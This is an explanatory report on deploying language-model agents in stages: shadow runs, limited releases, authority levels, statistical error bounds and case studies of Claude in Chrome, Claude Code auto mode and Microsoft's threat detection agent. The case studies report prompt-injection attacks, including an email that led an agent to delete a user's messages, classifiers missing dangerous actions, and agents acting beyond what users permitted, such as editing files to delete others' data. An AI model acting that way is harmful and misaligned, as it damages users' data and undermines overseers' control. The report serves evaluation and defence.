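Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, ran a monitor in shadow mode on a working language-model agent system. The monitor looks for cases where the system has turned an internal error into a convincing but false report. Its first shadow run exposed a false alarm that would have kept recurring. Wu fixed it and ran the monitor for 26 more days without a problem. He had set the conditions for switching it on before reading the shadow data.

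Over the next 12 days of live use, the monitor raised no alarms, so Wu reports its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined. A monitor that raises no alarms may also be broken. During development, Wu found that the connection meant to put the monitor's verdicts into effect had done nothing, without any visible error. A team running the account-alert agent in shadow mode can guard against this by inserting a known test attack each day and confirming that the expected proposal appears in the record.

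Medical researchers have more experience with this stage, which they call a silent trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial in 2024 at GOSH, a children's hospital in London. A model (not a language model) predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Clinicians could not see the predictions, which the researchers compared with the actual stays. This is a stronger comparison than one with clinicians' own predictions, which might also have been wrong.

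If no clear outcome is available, a team can judge the agent's decisions and people's decisions against a standard set in advance. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* did this for 493 past hospital admissions. The language model's choices matched the standard more often than the clinicians' did. The researchers call their method shadow mode, but it was closer to replay because it used past records. The study did not measure whether patients would have recovered better with the model's choices.

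Silent trials can reveal problems that affect only some people. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for checking results separately for different patient groups. For the account-alert agent, a low overall error rate could hide repeated wrongful endings among staff who travel or work at night. However, medicine has no settled method for silent trials that others could copy. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review that found researchers run these trials in very different ways and lack clear guidance.

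### What a shadow run cannot show

A shadow run cannot measure the effects of actions that nobody carries out. In medicine, *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for learning how a model behaves in new conditions, but randomised trials for measuring its effect on patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. A silent trial could have shown how often the model gave good advice, but not whether the advice changed patients' outcomes.

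The account-alert agent's shadow run also can't show how employees and attackers would respond, or whether the real session tool would accept each request. Its inputs also come from a company where analysts handled every alert. If an analyst disconnects an intruder at 9:05, the team never sees the damage that would have followed if the agent had closed the alert by itself. If the agent instead proposes ending a session at 9:01 and nobody does so until 9:30, the intruder may trigger several more alerts that ending it at 9:01 would have prevented. Counting the agent's correct responses to those alerts would credit it several times for catching the same attack.

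Analysts may also work differently once the agent can act. If they expect it to handle routine alerts, they may check the alerts it leaves them less carefully and miss attacks they caught during the shadow run.

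## Enabling a few real actions and widening them

In a controlled release, the agent's actions take effect for the first time, so the team has to choose the first one carefully.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automation in IT services, recommends starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. Ending an ordinary employee's session nearly meets these criteria. The account-alert agent proposes it 20 times a day, the employee can log in again, and the list of open sessions shows whether the action worked. Disabling an administrator's account is a poor first choice because it is rare and a mistake does far more harm.

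### Limiting the release along several dimensions

A team can limit a release in at least six ways:

| Dimension | Limit for the account-alert agent | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Action type | Ending sessions only | The harm from one mistake |
| Assets | Ordinary accounts, with no administrator or payroll accounts | The harm from one mistake |
| Users | Employees of one office | The number of people at risk |
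| Hours | 08:00 to 18:00, when the help desk is open | The time an employee waits for help |
| Rate | At most 5 endings an hour | The speed at which a mistake can repeat |
| Spending | A daily budget for model and tool use | The cost of an endless loop or a flood of alerts |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* adds limits on the number of tool calls, the data the agent may use and how long it may run. Software outside the model should enforce all these limits.

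It helps to work out the worst case that the combined limits allow. A limit of five ended sessions an hour allows 50 over a ten-hour day, or 1,400 in 28 days. If the team expects about five a day, a faulty agent could end ten times as many sessions as planned without breaking any limit. A daily cap of 15 would reduce the 28-day maximum to 420.

The team also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches a limit. GitLab lets customers set a monthly spending cap that pauses access to its agent platform once they reach it. A pause would inconvenience programmers, but if the account-alert agent paused, its alerts might go unread. An attacker could cause the pause by triggering false alerts until the agent had used up its budget or hourly quota. Alerts above the limit should therefore go to analysts, and reaching the limit should raise an alarm.

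### Two schemes of authority

GitLab divides an agent's authority into four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Suggest an action | "This session looks stolen" |
| Prepare | Create something for a person to apply | A completed request to end the session |
| Execute with approval | Act after an authorised person agrees | The session ends when an analyst clicks "approve" |
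| Execute within boundaries | Act alone within a set scope and pass on exceptions | The agent ends ordinary sessions and sends the rest to analysts |

GitLab advises teams to test an agent at the level of authority they could realistically give it, because good recommendations are weak evidence that it can safely make changes. The agent also doesn't need to control every part of an action. In one of GitLab's examples, an agent decides whether to undo a software release, and a tested script does the rollback. The account-alert agent could choose which session to end, and a fixed script could end it and check the result.

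The approval level is only safe if reviewers catch the agent's mistakes. GitLab's *Earn autonomy with evidence* warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none because it creates false confidence. A Mondaq article on agent pilots suggests measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes. A team could mix 20 deliberately wrong requests into the approval queue and set software to block them even if they are approved. If reviewers reject only eight, they catch 40% of the errors. At that rate, an agent that is wrong in 2% of its requests would still make wrong changes in about 1.2% of all requests.

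Bilal and colleagues describe authority as a contract with five parts, which become stricter as the agent gains power:

C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

Here, k is the level of authority. For ending sessions, the team might fill in the contract like this:

| Part | Meaning | Terms for ending sessions |
|---|---|---|
| T | Tools | Log search, the staff directory and the session-ending tool |
| R | Required evidence | The login record and at least one sign of an attack besides the alert |
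| G | Gates the agent cannot bypass | The account is ordinary, belongs to the chosen office and still has the session open |
| U | Rules for rollout, rollback and audit | One office for 28 days, a complete trace of every action and a period of observation afterwards |
| B | Budgets | 30 tool calls and five minutes per alert, plus a limit on acceptable risk |

In this contract, a gate is a check before a single action rather than the set of conditions for moving to the next stage.

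GitLab's levels specify who makes the final decision, and the contract sets the conditions that must be met before an action can happen. A team needs both, because two agents allowed to "execute within boundaries" can have very different boundaries. Bilal and colleagues propose the contract but have not validated it at every level.

They also list situations in which the agent should stop, such as missing evidence, repeated contradictions or an exhausted budget. A budget guarantees a stop only if the agent keeps using it up. For example, an agent that repeatedly produces empty plans makes no tool calls, so it would never reach a limit of 30 calls. A time limit enforced by separate software would stop it.

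### Why a percentage of traffic is a poor limit for rare actions

Suppose a website receives 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 will appear about 100 times on the first day. Most users who encounter it can reload the page, and engineers can switch everyone back to the old version.

If the account-alert agent received 1% of alerts, it would handle a real attack about once every ten days and end about six sessions in 28 days. Even if all six were correct, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 39%. The company would learn little, and the sample could still include the payroll account. Limiting the release by action, asset and office excludes the most harmful cases and leaves enough ordinary ones to learn from.

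Splitting alerts at random can also divide a single attack. If an intrusion raises three alerts, the agent may receive one and the analysts two, so neither sees the full pattern. Giving the agent all the alerts from certain offices or employees avoids this.

### Running the release

Before the release starts, the team chooses a comparison group and the outcomes it will count. Besides wrongful endings, these could include help-desk calls, lost work, how long an intruder stays connected and whether the intruder logs back in. Mondaq also recommends deciding in advance how long to measure and how to treat failed or excluded cases. Otherwise, someone could make the results look better later by leaving out awkward cases.

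The team could compare the office using the account-alert agent with a similar office where analysts still handle every alert and the agent stays in shadow mode. Suppose staff in both offices are struggling with a new login page, and complaints about lost sessions rise from 6 to 11 a week in the release office and from 6 to 9 in the comparison office. The agent's effect is then closer to two extra complaints a week than five. This estimate is rough because something else might have changed in only one office. With more offices, the team could make the comparison more reliable by choosing at random which ones use the agent.

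The plan names the person who may widen the release and the people who may stop it. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only the named owner should be able to restart it. Mondaq advises against moving automatically from a pilot to full deployment, so an inconclusive result should leave the agent's authority unchanged.

Some events should stop the agent without waiting for a person:

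- It changes an account outside the release.
- An action has no complete trace.
- The permission service or the monitor stops responding.
- The number of confirmed wrongful endings reaches a set limit.

The last condition involves a trade-off. These are the chances that the agent would be stopped during 140 independent actions:

| True error rate | Stop at the second error | Stop at the third error |
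|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 17% |
| 5% | 99% | 97% |

If a 1% error rate is acceptable, stopping at the third error avoids many interruptions and still catches nearly every agent with a 5% error rate. Otherwise, the stricter rule is better.

The agent should not stop every time its inputs change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which studies monitoring when true outcomes arrive late, highlights methods that react only to harmful changes. Alerts may double harmlessly after a busy week of hiring, but a doubling of wrongful endings would be harmful.

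The observation period has to be long enough for delayed harm to appear. An employee may discover lost work after returning from holiday, or an intruder may use a second session that nobody noticed. If it takes 14 days to confirm whether ending a session was right, only half of the 140 actions from a 28-day release will have settled results on the last day. Seventy settled actions without an error support an upper bound of 4.2% on the error rate. The team should wait until day 42 before counting all 140.

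The organization should then widen the agent's use one dimension at a time. If it expanded from one office to four and from ten hours a day to 24, with the same hourly limit for each office, the maximum would rise from 50 endings a day to 480. If errors then increased, nobody would know whether the new offices or the longer hours were responsible. Evidence from one office may apply fairly well to a similar office, but much less to a different action, such as disabling accounts. As *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* argues, promotion should depend on the authority an agent has already used, however capable its model is.

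That survey also recommends asking six questions before each increase in authority:

1. What evidence supports each of the agent's claims, and which systems and times does it cover?
2. Which tools can the agent call?
3. Which of those calls change something?
4. How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to act?
5. What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?
6. Which stage of testing supports the authority requested?

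### Why repeated looks can mislead

An ordinary 95% bound assumes that the team chose the number of actions in advance. If the team keeps checking and widens the release as soon as the result looks good, it gives an unsafe agent several chances to pass. *SLOACI* (2025), a paper on adaptive experiments, calls this "peeking" and notes that it can inflate the false positive rate.

Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate and the team checks after every action. The ordinary upper bound falls below 5% after 59 actions with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 actions. Its chance of passing at one of the three checks is about 9.3%, nearly twice what the team intended to allow.

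One correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the looks. With four weekly looks, each gets 1.25%. If the number of looks is unknown, the team can use the schedule in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work:

δ_n = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

In this formula, δ is the total chance of error (here 0.05), and δ_n is the share for look number n. The shares shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds δ, however many looks the team takes. With five actions a day and no errors, the bounds would be:

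| End of week | Actions | One planned look | Four equal shares | Unlimited weekly looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 70 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 105 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 140 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The one-look figures are valid only if the team uses just one of them to decide. A team that wants the 2.1% bound has to wait until the end of the fourth week to decide whether to widen.

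The team can still watch for harm continuously. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* permits fixed operational limits, such as stopping at the third error, alongside statistical tests. Checking often whether to stop an agent may interrupt a safe one, but it does not make it easier for an unsafe one to gain authority.

Each new version also brings another chance to pass by luck, so the same paper gives each new version's test the next number in a sequence that does not restart after a rejection or rollback. If a team applied the schedule above to versions instead of weekly looks, the first version would need about 350 clean runs to support a 1% limit, and the tenth would need about 810.

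*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes another method, which puts an upper bound on the probability of failures that testing has not yet revealed. The bound holds no matter when testers stop, but it assumes that every input is drawn independently from the same distribution. That assumption is doubtful once attackers start reacting to the agent.

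### Twenty-eight days in one office

The team now lets the account-alert agent end ordinary employees' sessions in one office, at most 5 an hour. It ends about 5 a day. After 28 days and the waiting period, none of the 140 endings has turned out to be wrong. With one planned look, the 95% upper bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 2.1%

The release adds less statistical evidence about the agent's judgement than the shadow run, which had 600 correct proposals and a bound of 0.5%. If the company expanded to 7,300 endings a year, a 2.1% error rate would mean about 150 wrongful endings. If the agent always judged both sessions in an attack the same way, the release's bound would double to 4.2%, just as the shadow run's bound would double.

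Adding the two sets together, for 740 successes and a bound of 0.4%, is reasonable only when judging the choice of session, and only if the office's cases resemble the company's. The shadow run never used the real session-ending tool, so the 140 live actions are the only evidence of what happens after the choice.

Suppose the tool reports success all 140 times, but the session list shows that two sessions reopened because a phone app had saved the login, and in nine other cases the intruder logged back in with the stolen password. These cases would not count as wrongful endings, but they would show that ending a session often fails to remove the intruder.

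The company might respond by letting the agent reset passwords as well. This new action has different risks, since a wrongful reset could lock out an employee who is travelling without the phone needed to confirm a new password. The agent should therefore propose resets in a shadow run before it performs any.

### What national cybersecurity agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) supports much of the approach described here. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May as joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends starting with limited access, increasing autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures. It also calls for rate limits and for human approval before high-impact actions. Designers or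 operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The guidance is more cautious about which tasks an agent should do. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks. Interpreted strictly, this would exclude the account-alert agent even when it only makes recommendations, because it reads sensitive login records. A looser interpretation might allow the agent to end ordinary sessions but require approval before it disables accounts.

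It gives no sample sizes, observation periods or comparison groups. The agencies consider current methods for evaluating agents immature, with gaps that make reliable validation nearly impossible, so they prioritize containing mistakes. That is sensible, but a team that increases access in phases still needs a measurable condition for moving to the next one.

Once an agent meets its threshold, GitLab suggests regularly asking why its autonomy has not widened, so those who want to wait have to justify the delay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. GitLab's approach may suit an agent that drafts tickets, but the agencies' position is safer for one that can lock people out, because its true error rate could still be substantial even after a month without errors.

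The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when uncertain. For the account-alert agent, this is safe only if an analyst is available to take the case. If no analyst is on duty at night, a stopped agent could leave an intruder connected until morning.

### Which stages to repeat after a change

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's authority as reversible. It lists changes that could make the authority inappropriate, including changes to the model, prompt, tools, memory and harness. A team could use the following plan as a minimum:

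| Change | Stages to repeat | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All stages, with the release back at its first limits | New mistakes in any part of the work |
| Prompt | Workflow and adversarial tests, replay and a short shadow run | Effects on cases the edit was not meant to change |
| Tool or its description | Component, workflow and adversarial tests, a shadow run and a limited release of actions that use the tool | Wrong choices, duplicate actions and new routes for attacks |
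| Wider permission | Component, workflow and adversarial tests, a shadow run and a limited release of the new action | Harm that the old permissions made impossible |
| Memory rule | Component tests of retrieval, workflow and adversarial tests over several sessions, replay and a shadow run | Revoked rules, planted instructions and leaks between users |

A new prompt or memory rule can also change which actions the agent takes, so the team should return to a limited release if replay or the shadow run shows a meaningful difference. Removing a permission usually needs less testing, but the team should still run workflow tests to check that the agent can finish its remaining work or hand it over.

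*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends assigning each change a risk level before testing it. Rewording a summary might be low risk, changing how the agent retrieves memories medium risk, and giving it access to sensitive data high risk. The level determines how long the limited release lasts and who has to approve it.

AWS warns that updates from a model's supplier, which the team does not control, can gradually reduce quality between releases. Where possible, the team should fix the exact model version and run a small set of known cases every day to detect unexpected changes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* also suggests returning an agent to shadow mode if its log coverage changes or it begins proposing more actions without enough evidence.

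*Soei* (2026), a proposed monitoring system for coding agents, would reduce an agent's authority automatically if a model upgrade worsened its results in repeated tests. The same approach helps with urgent security fixes. The company can install the fix immediately, repeat the tests while requiring approval before the agent ends any session, and restore the agent's earlier authority if the new version passes.

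### Turning incidents into regression tests

A regression test checks that an old failure has not returned. Suppose the repeated logouts of the travelling employee happen in live use. The team can turn this incident into a test:

1. Save the trace and the state of the affected systems, then replace personal details with invented ones.
2. Rebuild the case in the isolated environment and confirm that the old version still fails. If it passes, the copy has probably lost something that caused the incident.
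3. Write down the correct result. Here, the agent should pass the case to an analyst after the first ending.
4. Add similar cases with different names, countries and times, so that the fix cannot depend on one detail.
5. Add a real attack that looks almost the same, to check that the agent hasn't simply stopped ending sessions for anyone abroad.
6. Run the set after every change to the agent.

Near misses are also worth testing. If a permission rule blocks the agent from disabling the payroll account, the team can test whether the agent makes the same request again and whether the rule still blocks it. AWS warns that test sets nobody updates can keep producing good scores while new kinds of failure go unnoticed.

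A test may need many repetitions if the original failure was intermittent. If the old version fails one run in 20, it will pass a single retest 95% of the time without any repair. The team would need 59 independent clean runs of that case to show, at 95% confidence, that the new version fails less often.

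## Four released agents and what was measured

Anthropic, Microsoft and GitHub have published test results for four AI products that they later released or gave more authority. The results show what evidence each company had when it made that decision, and how reliable that evidence turned out to be.

### Claude in Chrome: from 1,000 users to every paid plan

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, using accounts the user has already logged in to. Any page or email it reads could contain a prompt injection. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of the company's paid plans.

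Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields hidden from users, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

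All these tests used an experimental autonomous mode. By default, the extension asked the user before it published anything, bought anything or shared personal data. Anthropic also blocked some types of site, including financial services, and sought testers whose work was not sensitive.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted that it could be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He acknowledged that the default settings were stricter, but thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

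Anthropic said in the announcement that it was limiting the release because internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of requests, websites and attacks that people encounter. It wanted a small group of trusted users to help find weaknesses, and it intended to bring attack success rates much closer to zero before a wider release.

Part of the disagreement is about exposure. Suppose each of the 1,000 users had Claude open 50 pages a day, and one page in 10,000 contained an attack. Claude would encounter 35 attacks a week, and at a success rate of 11.2%, about four would succeed. With a million users, about 4,000 a week would succeed. Like a canary release, a small pilot limits the total harm but not the harm to a user whose email an attacker reaches. Confirmations and blocked sites protect that user more. The pilot was easier to defend with those limits on than in autonomous mode,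 where Anthropic had measured the 11.2% rate.

The extension then reached more people in three steps:

| Date | Who could use it | Attack results at that point |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% with safeguards |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | About 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards |
| December 2025 | All paid plans | No new figure in the announcement |
| 2026 | All paid plans, with Claude approving its own actions by default | 0% to 0.3% for newer models, on harder attacks |

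The November figure came from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic said that 1% "still represents meaningful risk". The figure is the share of attacks Claude encountered that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* shows how much the November result depended on which attacks were used. By 2026, no attack in the company's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers. These attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 16.7% of the time when it had the best safeguards of November 2025. The safeguards therefore stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have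 succeeded.

Some of the stronger attacks may not have existed in November, and Anthropic had also changed its grading method and the model's reasoning settings. The gap between 1% and 16.7% is still a good reason not to estimate future risk from success against known attacks.

The newer models did much better on the harder test. Opus 5 failed 3.8% of the time without safeguards. With safeguards, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic used these results to support changing how the agent's actions are approved, as well as its availability. Software now checks each action against the user's request and approves it automatically, unless the user turns this off. The announcements do not include how many attacks users encountered during the pilot or how many succeeded.

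### Auto mode: a classifier that approves actions

The software that approves those browser actions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally prompted users to approve commands and file changes, and they approved 93% of requests. In March 2026, Anthropic previewed auto mode, which lets a classifier make most of these decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action. Read-only tools run without a check, as do edits to files in the project folder, because users can review those edits through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Withholding these makes it harder for the agent, or for hostile text it has read, to influence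 the classifier's decision.

The classifier has two stages. A quick check leans towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first would block. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full process 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions let through, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

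Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so it misses overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who reviewed every action carefully.

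### An independent test of ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) focused on that weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to change. For instance, a user might ask it to cancel an old computing job when several similar jobs belonged to other people. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%). File edits, which bypassed the classifier by design, made up 93 of the 253 actions. All 51 unsafe edits went ahead.

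The bypass explains only part of the result. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

One task, deleting old stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would be 37 of 58, or 64%. In that task, the project folder contained a file listing the stored items, and the agent often edited the list when it could not find the usual command. Many software projects have no such file. But when such a file controls a live system, an edit can do harm before anyone reviews it, so Anthropic's reason for exempting file edits does not apply.

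### The case for making auto mode the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic argued that auto mode only had to be as safe as the approvals people gave in practice. By then, users were approving 97% of requests.

To test those approvals, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%).

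| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person allowed** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring these testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. People also became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they may have paid less attention than someone protecting a company's database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is deciding what the user has permitted. The study is strong evidence that the classifier is better than inattentive approval, but it does not compare it with careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes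 to production systems themselves.

The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison concerns harm in real use, but it divides harmful sessions by flagged sessions rather than by all sessions, so the rates can differ even when neither mode is safer. For example, both modes could have 24 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, all of them flagged. If the software flagged 381 manual sessions per 10,000 but 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. It might flag more auto mode sessions if it also flagged many attempts that the classifier had blocked. Users also chose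 their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A rate per 10,000 sessions of similar work would be more convincing.

In October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would also use auto mode by default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version of Claude Code made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

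### Why the miss rates differ

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11.0% |
| Real overreach by the agent | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions that reached the classifier | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, including file edits | 142 | 81.0% |

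Differences in how difficult the cases were probably explain most of the spread. Sending a password to an unknown website is suspicious whatever the user asked for, but cancelling a job is normal, and the only sign that the agent has chosen the wrong job may be its owner's name. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%.

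The same classifier can have very different average miss rates depending on the mix of cases. If 90% of dangerous actions were clear, with an 11% miss rate, and 10% were ambiguous, with a 70% miss rate, the overall miss rate would be about 17%. The real mix is unknown, but a team whose users often give vague instructions should expect more misses than a team whose users name exact targets.

The classifier also changed between the tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate, which includes the attacks Anthropic used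 to improve the classifier, fell from 12% to 7%.

### What zero successes in 720 attacks established

Anthropic also hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. For any one of these models, the 95% upper bound depends on what counts as an independent result:

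attempts independent: 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

only scenarios independent: 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%

The second bound applies if all ten attempts at a scenario would always end the same way. The truth probably lies between these extremes.

The test also provides little evidence about how much the classifier helps. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The same attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which shows more clearly what a reviewer can add. That comparison is limited because the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against any of the models in the test.

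Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a new attack that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. This result does not contradict either bound, because both apply only to scenarios like the ones Trajectory Labs used.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the researcher as Johann Rehberger and reports that Anthropic told him the behaviour was "working as designed". If so, users need a safeguard other than auto mode. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

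### Measuring the damage instead of the decision

A classifier can also approve a command that looks harmless but does damage when it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to clear out old build files. The command deletes only those files in one project but also deletes the source code in another, because a file in the project determines what the command does. A classifier that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

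They therefore counted tasks that ended in harm. Of 682 tasks with risks such as leaked passwords and deleted data, 19.7% ended in harm without any approval system and 14.8% with auto mode. For 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 71.6% and 62.7%.

The agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, so these figures do not describe the product Anthropic ships. The runs without approval also seem to have used a different harness. In a second comparison, Wu and colleagues kept the harness and both models the same but replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the project and judges the effects before accepting them. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. The large drop on the second set supports their explanation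 that the classifier lacked information about the commands' effects, since a stricter reading of the same text would not have supplied it.

### Microsoft's threat detection agent

Microsoft's agent investigates security incidents in Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, and looks for parts of an attack that existing alerts have missed. It chooses which records to search, forms possible explanations and looks for evidence for and against each one. If it finds something new, it alerts the customer's security team, but it does not approve or block anything.

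Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, report results from an agent already used by tens of thousands of organisations. It raised alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Over 120 days, customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts and judged 871 of them correct, a precision of 80.1%. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the first stage of an attack, when there is little evidence and an unusual login may be innocent.

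Customers chose which alerts to grade, so the graded alerts may differ from the ungraded ones. The ten organisations with the most grades supplied 23% of them, so the sample does not mainly reflect a few large customers. Some grades may also be wrong, because a customer can mistake an attack for ordinary administrative work.

Grading every alert perfectly would still not show how many attacks the agent missed. Suppose the 871 correct alerts each concerned a different hidden attack, and the agent found no others. It would have found 87% of the hidden attacks if the organisations had 1,000 in that period, but 9% if they had 10,000. Precision would be 80.1% in both cases. To estimate the misses, Microsoft would need experts to investigate a random sample of the 85% of incidents in which the agent raised no alert, as well as some incidents that it never investigated.

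Freitas and Gharib tested the agent offline on 10 complex incidents, such as ransomware attacks. They removed all the alerts from one phase of each attack, and the agent had to find the missing activity in the remaining records. With GPT-5.4, its average F1 score was 0.78, with precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.66, meaning it missed about a third of the hidden activity.

The live results came from GPT-4.1, but the offline test used a newer model, so the 80.1% and the 0.78 describe different versions of the agent. GPT-4.1's average F1 on the same 10 offline incidents was 0.65, which supports upgrading to the newer model. The offline precision may also be higher partly because every test incident was a real attack, which left fewer innocent explanations for suspicious activity.

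The hidden activity stood in for attacks that Microsoft's other software misses. But that software had originally detected all of it, or there would have been no alerts to remove. The agent's main purpose is to find activity that no existing product detects, which may be harder to find.

In a separate review of 1,764 alerts, Microsoft's experts judged that 83.7% uncovered a missing stage of an attack and 1.5% were redundant or of little value. This suggests that the agent adds information, but it does not show how often a security team used that information to stop an attack. Stopping an attack would also depend on speed, and the median investigation of a single incident took 28 minutes.

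### GitHub's secret scanning

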